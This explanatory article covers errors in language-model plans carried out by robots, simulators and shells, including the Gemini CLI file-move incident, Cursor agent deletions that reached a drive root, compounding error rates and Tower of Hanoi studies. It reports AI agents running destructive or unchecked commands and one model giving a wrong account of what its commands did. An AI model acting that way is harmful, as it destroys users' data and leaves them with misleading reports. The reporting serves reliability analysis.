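# Errors in Language-Model Plans Executed by Software and Simulators

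## What happens when software executes a generated plan

A language model is a computer program that produces text, including lists of commands. Given a request to put a cup away, run a chemical assay or compute the air flow over a wing, it can write a plan, an ordered sequence of actions for other software to execute. That software, called the executor, may be a laboratory scheduler, a machine tool controller, a robot, a physics simulator or a computer's command line.

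A person makes a request in words, the model writes a plan, and the executor turns each line into a motor movement, a file operation or a computation. These actions change something in the world or in the computer. Unlike an error in an essay, which stays on the page until a reader notices it, an error in a plan takes effect when the software executes it, and the actions after it then run in circumstances they were not written for.

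### State, precondition and effect

Planning researchers had terms for describing plan execution long before language models. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes each action of a box-pushing robot with a precondition, a list of facts the action deletes and a list of facts it adds. To go through a door, for example, the robot must be in the first room and the door must connect that room to the second. The action deletes the fact that the robot is in the first room and adds the fact that it is in the second.

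In current terms, the state is everything about the system that decides what the next action will do. A precondition is what must be true of the state for an action to work, and an effect is the change that the action makes to the state. Execution then comes down to one line:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state before action a(t), and f is the rule that determines the next state. After two actions, the state is s(2) = f(f(s(0), a(0)), a(1)), so the result of the second action depends on the first, as does the result of every later action. If a(0) is wrong, a(1) acts on a different state and may have a different effect, even though a(1) itself is unchanged. For example, "turn left" leads into one corridor if the robot has gone forward and into another if it never moved.

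A later action in a plan can correct an earlier error. If a plan sets a heater to the wrong temperature and two actions later sets it to the right one, the heater will reach the right temperature, but a sample that sat on it in between may be permanently damaged.

A model that writes a whole plan at once cannot read the state s(t) before each step, yet each step assumes a particular state. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for executable plans, describes errors that occur when the assumed state differs from the actual one. For example, a plan may instruct the robot to open a refrigerator that is already open, pour from an empty container, or fetch an object from a place where it no longer is. The most common errors in *SIMMER* involved the robot's own body, such as grabbing an egg with a hand that already held a bowl.

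The equation also leaves out changes that no action causes. A correct plan can fail, for example, if somebody shuts the drawer while the arm is moving toward it. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) separates actions, which the executor controls, from events, which it does not, and lets f return a set of possible next states instead of a single one.

*Deliberation with Deterministic Models* (2016), a chapter of the textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, defines f as a partial function, so f has no value where an action does not apply. In a physical system, however, every command has some result. What a robot arm does when told to put a cup into a closed drawer depends on the executor.

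### A plan without its first action

For example, a one-handed robot might be given the plan "open drawer, pick up cup, put cup in drawer, close drawer". At the start, the drawer is closed, the cup is on the table and the hand is empty.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Drawer closed, hand empty | Drawer open |
| Pick up cup | Cup on table, hand empty | Cup in hand |
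| Put cup in drawer | Cup in hand, drawer open | Cup in drawer, hand empty |
| Close drawer | Drawer open, hand empty | Drawer closed |

Now suppose that the model leaves out the first action. The other three are word for word what they were.

A halting executor checks each action's preconditions before running it. It picks up the cup, then stops with an error at the third line of the table because the drawer is closed. This is an immediate failure, meaning that the executor detects it at the action whose precondition is not met. The error message will name "put cup in drawer", but the fault lies two actions earlier. Sending "open drawer" at this point does not help because the robot's hand is full. The robot must first put the cup down.

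*Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports plans that failed at step 0 or step 1 in a simulator called Robotouille, because the robot's hand was in the wrong state or because no action had moved the robot to the table where it was to work. Such an error made the whole plan fail, even if the rest of the schedule was perfect. The same errors appeared with all four language models tested, and the paper attributes them to a mismatch between two representations of the world rather than to any weakness in the models.

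A skipping executor passes over the failed action. "Close drawer" also fails its precondition, so the executor skips it, reaches the end of the list and reports completion. The robot is still holding the cup, but the kitchen looks as if the plan had worked, because the table is clear and the drawer is shut. The next plan that begins with "pick up" will fail because the robot's hand is full, and nothing in that plan will show why. This is a latent failure, an error that lets execution continue but spoils the result. Papers on scientific simulation call it a silent error. Some formal treatments of planning build the skipping executor into their definitions by stipulating that an action with an unmet precondition changes nothing.

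A blind executor runs each step without testing anything first. Given "put cup in drawer" when the drawer is closed, it computes a path to where the inside of the open drawer would be and moves the arm along it until the cup hits the drawer front. This is a collision, which means that two things need the same place or resource at the same time. Two files with the same name can also collide. If the cup breaks, the failure is irreversible, because no later action can undo it. A robot with a force sensor may stop at the moment of contact, which makes the failure immediate as well as irreversible. Without a sensor, the robot may keep pushing against the closed drawer and report success.

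All of this follows from one ordering error, meaning an action that comes too early or too late, or whose enabling action is missing. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate business software, uses a narrower category that includes only actions in the wrong sequence and classifies omissions separately. This distinction is useful for diagnosing a model but makes little difference to the executor. The drawer is closed when the cup arrives whether "open drawer" is missing from the plan or comes last.

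Some systems add missing steps themselves. In *LookPlanGraph* (2025), a language model may tell a robot to pick up an object that is inside a closed container. A rule-based simulator then infers that the goal is to take the object out, and inserts "open container" before the pick-up. This method works when the plan is well formed but incomplete, and it depends on a correct record of which containers are closed.

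### Open and closed loops

In open-loop execution, the executor runs a finished plan without showing the model intermediate results. In closed-loop execution, the model sees results during execution and can change its next action. Strands Agents' *Robots Sim*, a software library for controlling simulated robots, supports both. In its open-loop mode, the model specifies a task and a separate control policy runs it to completion. In its closed-loop mode, the model looks at camera images after each batch of steps and adapts its instructions.

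华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese financial press, reports results from RoboColiseum, a platform for testing robot control in simulation. When the testers removed the feedback on how far each action had missed its aim, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

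The testers also removed the record of earlier actions. The system put a block into a box in all four layouts with the record and in two without it. In the failed runs, the robot already held the block and then kept trying the same placement. Four layouts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the way the runs failed fits the equation, because removing the record deprived the model of part of s(t).

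An executor can also monitor the state without using a language model. PLANEX, built by Fikes and colleagues, checked at every step whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part had to run next, and whether that part could run in the current state. It searched backwards from the goal for the shortest remaining part of the plan whose preconditions held, so it could skip an action that had become unnecessary by chance or repeat one that had failed. If no part qualified, it requested a new plan. The same test would reject the shortened drawer plan before the arm moved, because that plan as a whole requires the drawer to be open at the start.

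Feedback is limited because it arrives after the action. It can help a robot recover when it is stuck holding a cup, but it can't undo the damage if the robot has already broken the cup.

### Two uses of a simulator

A simulator is software that computes what actions would do, and people use simulators for two quite different purposes.

One is rehearsal, in which the plan runs in simulation before it runs on the real machine. The simulator is sometimes a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular installation that takes the same commands. A crash in simulation does no physical damage. The value of rehearsal depends on how closely the simulator's f matches the machine's, and the match is never exact. Fikes and colleagues gave the reasons in 1972: an operation may not accomplish what it should, sensor data may be inaccurate, and mechanical tolerances introduce errors.

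The simulator's rules can also be incomplete. *TESS* (2026) used a language model to write the precondition and effect functions that served as the simulator. The researchers inspected these functions by hand and found them accurate in most cases, but the functions let a robot with both hands full operate another object, open a dishwasher mid-cycle, and switch on an unplugged appliance. A simulator that lacks the rule "the drawer must be open" would accept the shortened drawer plan.

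The other purpose is to obtain the simulator's own output. For example, an engineer may compute the stress in a bracket without running the plan on a real machine afterwards. If the plan sets the material's stiffness after the solver has finished, the run still completes but returns a wrong value. Latent failures therefore matter more in this use than in rehearsal, where running the plan on the real machine will eventually expose a false result.

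### A language model at the controls

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) reports a test in which each model directly controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks came from household and light industrial work. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored on ten episodes in new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

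OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Success varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, and most played the full melody on a toy piano in most episodes. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

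Artificial Analysis judged success by the final state, which is the right way to guard against an executor that skips steps. The dishwasher task requires the dish to rest in the rack with the robot's hands away from it, so a robot still holding the dish has failed even if it reports success. The tasks also differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. On the piano, only the last key presses have to match the melody, so a model can strike a wrong note and start again. The coffee task allows at most 5% of the water to spill, and the robot can't put spilled water back in the kettle. This difference probably explains only part of the spread in results, though, since a robot can often retrieve a dish that missed the rack.

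A model's score in robot tests also depends on how it is connected to the robot. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

### Kinds of checker

A checker is any program, model or person that examines a plan before it runs. There are six main kinds.

- A syntax check tests whether each line is a command that the executor accepts; the shortened drawer plan passes.
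- A rule check steps through the plan with a table of preconditions and effects like the one above, and stops at "put cup in drawer".
- Simulation computes more of what would happen, including shapes and forces, and can show the cup meeting the drawer front.
- A formal proof establishes mathematically that no run of the plan can reach a forbidden state, given stated assumptions about the system.
- In model review a language model reads the plan and looks for faults; if it reads its own plan without outside feedback, the term is self-critique.
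- In human review a person does the reading, and may know something about the kitchen that no file records.

The difference between the first kind and the second is the important one for ordering errors. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction in its labels for the actions of a travel-planning model. An "illegal action" is not a valid action at all. "Precondition not met" marks a valid action taken at the wrong time, such as writing the final itinerary before the model has any information about hotels. To find an unmet precondition, a checker needs some representation of the state, and how well it finds these errors depends on how good that representation is.

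Model review is weak at catching missing actions, the kind of error in the drawer example. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans for 71 instructions from five small language models and found missing, superfluous and misplaced actions in plans from all five. A version of its checker that used Anthropic's Claude cut ordering errors by nearly 40% compared with the best alternative method, but the score for missing actions barely changed, from 10.38 to 10.17. A plausible reason is that two actions in the wrong order are both in the plan to compare, while a missing action is not.

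Many systems send the checker's error message back to the model, which rewrites the plan until the checker accepts it. This repair loop can fix only errors the checker detects. For example, if the checker tested only syntax, it would accept the three-action drawer plan on the first pass.

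## Files lost after a failed command

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to move the files in one folder to another, and then could not find them. Gemini CLI was a Google program that let a language model read files and run commands on a user's computer. Google shut it down in June 2026 (*Vibe Coding Weekly #36*). Gupta published an account titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files", and news sites repeated it. He later found the files at the top level of his C: drive. Files can be lost in the way the widely circulated explanation describes, but that is probably not what happened to his.

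Gupta was a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware and, according to Slashdot, made clear that he was not a developer. He was working on Windows, in a test folder on his desktop. He asked the model to rename that folder and to move everything in it to one called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the order of events. The model answered that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there. Two commands did most of the work:

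```
mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The first command creates a folder. The two dots stand for the folder one level up, here the desktop, and the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The model ran the second command without checking whether the new folder existed. It then listed the old folder, found the subfolders still in it, and moved them one at a time.

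Gupta found no new folder on his desktop. He asked the model to reverse the moves, but it failed because it looked for the files in the wrong place. It then wrote that the mkdir command had "likely failed silently", that it had misread the later moves as successful, and that the loss was irreversible. These errors occurred even though the model was working in a closed loop.

### Three files and one name

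Gupta's analysis, like the model's, began with a failed mkdir. The damage then came from how the Windows move command treats its target. According to tldr pages' *move*, a short command reference, the command moves the file into the target if the target is an existing folder, and otherwise renames the file to the target's name.

Suppose a plan moves a.txt, b.txt and c.txt to "project", one after the other. In the right-hand column, we assume that Windows overwrites files without a confirmation prompt.

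| Command | If the folder "project" exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| move a.txt ..\project | Folder holds a.txt | A file named "project" holds the contents of a.txt |
| move b.txt ..\project | Folder holds a.txt and b.txt | "project" holds the contents of b.txt; those of a.txt are gone |
| move c.txt ..\project | Folder holds all three | "project" holds the contents of c.txt; those of a.txt and b.txt are gone |

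Three files are moved to the same name, so each move after the first overwrites the previous file. With n files, n − 1 are lost and only the last one moved remains. Creating the folder after the first move does not help, because mkdir fails when a file already has that name.

In the drawer plan, the missing first action left the robot with an instruction it could not carry out. Here the folder is missing, but the three move commands still run, renaming files instead of moving them into it. Each command succeeds, so no error is reported and the failure is latent, as failures in kitchen plans often are.

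According to Microsoft's documentation, Windows prompts by default before overwriting a file, unless the command runs from a batch script, which is a file of commands that run unattended. The option "/y" also turns the prompt off, and an environment variable called COPYCMD can preset that option. A person typing the three commands would therefore normally see a prompt at the second one, with b.txt and c.txt still intact. A script would lose two files without any prompt.

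Gemini CLI does not clearly fit either case. Google's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* explains that on Windows the program ran each command through "cmd.exe /c", and warns that a command waiting for an answer could make the tool hang. Microsoft's page does not say whether a command run this way counts as part of a batch script. Three moves might therefore have overwritten two files, or the tool might have hung at the second move.

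### Where the files went

Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had produced his technical analysis with the help of AI. Readers on the programmers' site Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces, soon noticed that the Microsoft page he cited for the renaming rule does not contain it. The rule is correct for a single file, but Gemini CLI used an asterisk to move all the files in one command. Two readers said that Windows refuses such a command when the target folder is missing, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". A third said that Windows creates the folder and completes the move. Neither behavior would overwrite any files.

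If the files had overwritten one another, the last one should still have been on the desktop under the name "anuraag_xyz project", but one reader noted that the session's output showed no such file. The files had clearly left their old location, because the listing after the first move showed only subfolders there. From this, one reader guessed that mkdir had succeeded and created the folder in an unexpected place. Another suggested looking in the root, the top level of the drive.

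The files were in the C:\ root. Another reader quoted a correction that Gupta had posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, in which he said he had found them there "upon a deeper search". The correction is second-hand, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* describes Gupta's original GitHub post as deleted. But the correction matches what the session showed, unlike the claim that the files were overwritten. It has spread less widely than the first report, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still describes the moves as overwriting all but one file.

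The model's explanation was wrong about the loss but roughly right that the files were in "an unknown location". Gupta's explanation was wrong about the overwriting. Both assumed mkdir had failed, but it probably had not.

The folder meant for the desktop most likely ended up in the root because of the quotation marks around its path. The path needs them because it contains a space, and a program that passes a command to another program often escapes each quotation mark with a backslash. The Windows command interpreter does not follow that convention. It would treat the added backslash as the start of the path, and a path that starts with a backslash starts at the root of the current drive. The root has no parent folder, so the two dots in the path would have no effect. Mkdir would then create C:\anuraag_xyz project and report success, and every later move would have an existing destination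 folder. This is an inference, since Gupta's correction gives the folder's location but not the cause.

### A deletion that reached the root

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has had a similar problem with a deletion command. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, the company's staff confirmed that certain combinations of quotation marks can reduce a path to the root of the drive. The command "rmdir /s /q" then deletes far more than the intended folder, bypassing the Recycle Bin.

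The best-documented case is in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report with a log from 28 July 2026. The agent tried to delete one temporary folder on the D: drive. The logged command has the correct path for that folder, with a backslash before each inner quotation mark. It ran for about 41 seconds. The error messages listed paths across the drive, including other projects and the editor's program files, and the temporary folder was still there afterward. The user suspected that a backslash next to a quotation mark had broken the path.

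A misdirected move and a misdirected deletion look similar, but the move leaves the files intact in another location, while the deletion is irreversible unless a copy exists or recovery software works.

### Checking one action before the next

Every command returns an exit status, which is zero for success and another number for failure. Google's documentation lists it among the results that Gemini CLI gave the model, with an instruction to check it. The shell can also check it automatically. If "&&" joins two commands, the second runs only if the first succeeds. If mkdir had really failed, this would have stopped the plan before any file moved. It can also stop a plan unnecessarily, because mkdir reports an error when the folder already exists, even though the move would have worked.

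However, if mkdir created the folder in the wrong place, it returned an exit status of zero and the check would have passed. The check would not have protected the three files in the table either. One Hacker News reader tried the equivalent on Linux by moving a single file to a missing folder, and the command renamed the file and returned zero. *[Windows] Agent Shell tool silently no-ops* describes another Cursor bug, in which every command returned zero and did nothing if the project's path contained the character "#". The deletion on the D: drive did return an error status, 32, but only after the command had finished.

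Checking for the folder is a stronger test because it examines the file system directly. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis identified this "read-after-write" check as the missing step. It would have caught a failed mkdir, and it would have prevented the three-file collision if it tested specifically for a folder rather than for anything with that name. If the folder was created in the wrong place, whether the check reveals the error depends on how the model runs it. If the model checks for "..\anuraag_xyz project" and the same quoting fault changes the path, the shell looks in the root and reports that the folder exists. Listing the desktop by its full path, without quotation marks, would have shown that the folder was not there.

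The model may have had trouble doing that with its other tools. It wrote that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder, but its shell commands had just moved files out of that folder. An agent cannot confirm its own work in a location it can write to but not read, so here a person had to check.

A plan can also use an option that guards against overwriting. On Windows, "/-y" makes the move command prompt before it overwrites a file, and on Linux, "--no-clobber" makes the equivalent command leave existing files alone. In the three-file example, either option would save b.txt and c.txt. The file a.txt would still lose its name and extension but keep its contents. The Linux option is better for an unattended program, because nobody may be there to answer the Windows prompt. Neither option would have helped Gupta, whose files overwrote nothing.

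A simpler safeguard against the renaming rule is to end the target with a backslash, which marks it as a folder. Microsoft's example does this, and a reader who tried it with a missing folder got an error and no moved file. But the user in the D: drive case blamed a backslash before a closing quotation mark for the broken path. A trailing backslash can make one command safer and another more dangerous, depending on which programs process the path.

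Rehearsing the commands on a copy of the folder would have exposed the misplaced files, since they would have vanished from the copy in the same way. The rehearsal has to use the same executor as the real run. In the "#" bug, the identical commands worked when a person typed them into the editor's terminal, so testing them by hand would not have revealed the bug. Rehearsing inside a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, is safer still because a path that escapes to the root reaches only the container's root. However, a rehearsal in a Linux container is a poor test of a plan for Windows, because the quoting rules are different.

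Human approval of each command gives limited protection here because Gupta's two commands and the logged deletion all look correct. A participant in the Cursor thread argued that a reviewer would catch the collapse only by mentally expanding the path as the interpreter does, "which nobody does mid-task", and Cursor's staff agreed. The staff still recommended approval for every shell command, along with the editor's protections against deletion. They acknowledged that those protections did not yet cover every variant of the quoting fault. A program could work out the final absolute path and refuse to delete it if it is the root of a drive. For a move, the program could compare that path with the folder the user asked for.

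Backups are the one measure that works whatever the cause of the loss, though they don't detect errors. Several Hacker News readers said that they save a version of their project with Git, a tool that records successive versions of files, before letting a model change it. Git keeps its history in a folder called ".git", usually inside the project, where an agent can delete it too. This happened to the user kingarrrt, according to the Gemini CLI bug report *agent deletes user's .git*. While repairing a project, the agent renamed one .git folder as a backup, and by the end of the repair a .git folder was gone. The user recovered the data because the file system, ZFS, had been taking its own snapshots.

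## How small error rates grow over long runs of moves

Gupta's files went missing after two commands. Many plans need hundreds, and over a run that long, even a model that is almost always right will probably make at least one mistake.

Suppose that each step is right with probability p, that errors at different steps are independent, and that any error ruins the run. Two steps then succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

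n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to one half after about 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step, which look like stagnation on short tests, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. But a 50% success rate is low for a plan that moves a machine, and a model with 99.9% accuracy per step can complete only about ten steps with 99% reliability.

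Now add a checker that examines each step before it runs, catches a share c of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. After a rejection the model tries again. Each attempt produces an accepted right step with probability p and an accepted wrong step with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), so an accepted step is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If a model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and a checker catches a fraction c = 0.9 of its errors, retrying the rejected steps raises the per-step success rate to about 99.9%. The run length at which the chance of success falls to half then rises from 69 steps to about 687, with less than 1% more attempts. A checker that catches only half the errors raises it to about 138. These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first. A model that keeps proposing the same wrong step, or replaces it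 with one the checker can't detect, will gain less.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. The words supplied the plan, so the model didn't have to make one. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had them answer without written reasoning.

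All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Earlier errors carried forward can't explain the fall, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds correctly to its own previous total, even when that total is wrong.

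To find the cause, the researchers edited the model's record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record was fully correct, so length alone reduces accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Self-conditioning probably occurs because training teaches language models to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a text full of them.

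When Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, earlier errors no longer made later answers less accurate. At turn 100, the models were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in one reply. The researchers measured the most words each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. GPT-5 probably makes errors more often when it writes plans, because each action in a plan depends on the ones before it, whereas numbers can be added in any order.

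### Inherited errors and new ones

A wrong step can leave behind a wrong value, which can make later results wrong even when the later steps are carried out correctly. It can also make new errors more likely, as in self-conditioning.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated the first kind. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger and numbered 8,000 records in sequence without an error. Serval then raised one of the model's own numbers by 10 in the transcript, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a short reminder of the true count preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. In a closed loop, the executor could supply such a reminder by reporting the actual state after each action. However, in a separate test, irrelevant text before each message made the counter fail in every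 run.

Inherited errors are also common in larger tasks. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, errors specific to long runs made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and a larger share of other models' failures. The largest group of these errors came from turns that were correct in themselves but started from a wrong earlier result.

Self-conditioning matters for the repair loop because the model sees its rejected plan again. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that performance dropped by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems when they started over after a failure than when they saw their failed program, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat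 a call they have just seen fail, and that quoting the call in the error message roughly doubled the chance of a repeat. At least for small models, a checker's message should therefore describe the fault without repeating the faulty action.

### Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiments on long runs use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the top n − 1 must move to the middle peg before the largest can move to the third, and then move again, onto the largest disk. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, or 2^n − 1.

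| Disks | Moves | Success if p = 99% | Success if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. Even a model with a constant error rate per move will therefore solve most puzzles up to some number of disks and almost none with a few disks more.

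In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had models write out the complete list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A simulator then ran the list and checked each move against the rules. The models never saw the disks' positions during the run. Reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that these models are limited in how they reason and follow logical steps.

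Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for a 12-disk solution but not a 13-disk one. Models also break off long lists early, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, has no solution for six or more pairs of travelers in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticized the unsolvable cases too.

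Apple's revised paper omits River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It reports that the first wrong move in Hanoi typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Output limits can't explain errors that early, so Apple's argument is stronger for these sizes. The data also don't fit a constant error rate. With a constant rate, the number of disks would not affect how soon the first error comes, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12.

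Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Instead of listing 32,767 moves, the model writes a short program, and the computer does the repetition without error. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a different problem. Without tools, frontier models collapsed as the number of reasoning steps grew, while running code kept their success per step much steadier. Using a program this way only works where some rule generates the moves.

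A later study suggests why p^n fits badly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 an explicit rule for every move of a ten-disk tower and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. The researchers propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text, accumulate together until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which an answer can go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

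accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

This curve stays high for longer than p^n and then drops faster. At half the length where success falls to 50%, it gives a success rate of 94%. Extrapolating from that point with p^n would predict 88% at twice the length, where the curve gives 50%. The formula fit most of the study's eight tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

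### Voting on each move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering. They sent a separate request for every move, containing the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position. Since no request included older moves, the model had no long history of its own errors to imitate.

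For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that only one wrong answer is in the running. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by the factor ((1 − p)/p)^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

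p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves. The chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves is then 34%, but it rises to 99% with k = 4. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes the method affordable. The researchers aimed for a 95% chance of success and used k = 3, which is enough if the model errs on fewer than about one move in 270.

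They also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Overlong answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. The run finished without an error.

Voting on whole solutions is much weaker, because a long solution is rarely right from start to finish. When Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote over complete answers, the lengths their models could manage barely increased.

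### Errors with a common cause

Voting requires no knowledge of the puzzle, but the right answer must be the most common one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues found a few moves with much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds of voting. Voting lowers accuracy at any step where the model is right less than half the time. If the model is right 45% of the time, the right answer wins the vote 35% of the time with k = 3 and 12% with k = 10.

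*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces in a row have to change places. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12, far fewer than a large Tower of Hanoi. The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, usually because it dropped one piece when copying out a long row of identical red ones. With a separate request and a vote for each move, it solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11 and 16% with n = 12.

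Their remedy is to have the model forecast eight moves at a time whenever the quick votes disagree, and to count votes from forecasts that began at the current and previous positions. The model may get a move right in the middle of a forecast even if it gets the same move wrong at the start. The remedy raised success at n = 12 to 56%. The difficult steps differed between models, so a vote among several models might also help.

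Errors with a common cause also occur when the model calls real software. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. Software did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four numbers through 196 calls in the right order. Of the 34 runs through one provider that produced a code, 21 were correct. Another 71 produced no code, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted.

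If the errors in the completed runs were spread evenly, there would be about one every 400 steps. But seven long runs skipped the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47 of 64, and no successful run did. Repeating the run and taking a vote might not remove an error like that, but a checker that counts the rounds would catch it every time. Success rates also fell sharply when the model's own earlier reasoning was missing from the context. Cutting the record, as in the Hanoi experiment, is safe only if each request contains everything the next step needs.

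### Errors that can be undone

Models can also recover from many errors, but the formula treats every error as fatal. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which models operated websites and desktop programs. In one run, the model typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site, noticed the problem at the next step and reopened the site three steps later. Across all the runs, the models corrected 725 of 1,403 errors without outside help. They corrected 55% of errors in the desktop tasks, which three models from Anthropic and Moonshot performed, and 33% in the web tasks, which GPT-5 performed, so the difference could come from the models or the tasks.

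If each step is correct with probability p and a share u of errors does no lasting harm, the rate of fatal errors per step is (1 − p)(1 − u). When p is 99%, the run length with a 50% chance of success is 69 steps if every error is fatal and about 144 steps if u is 52%. The share u depends heavily on what the executor controls, since a misplaced word is easier to fix than a deleted file.

### Failure rates over a whole task

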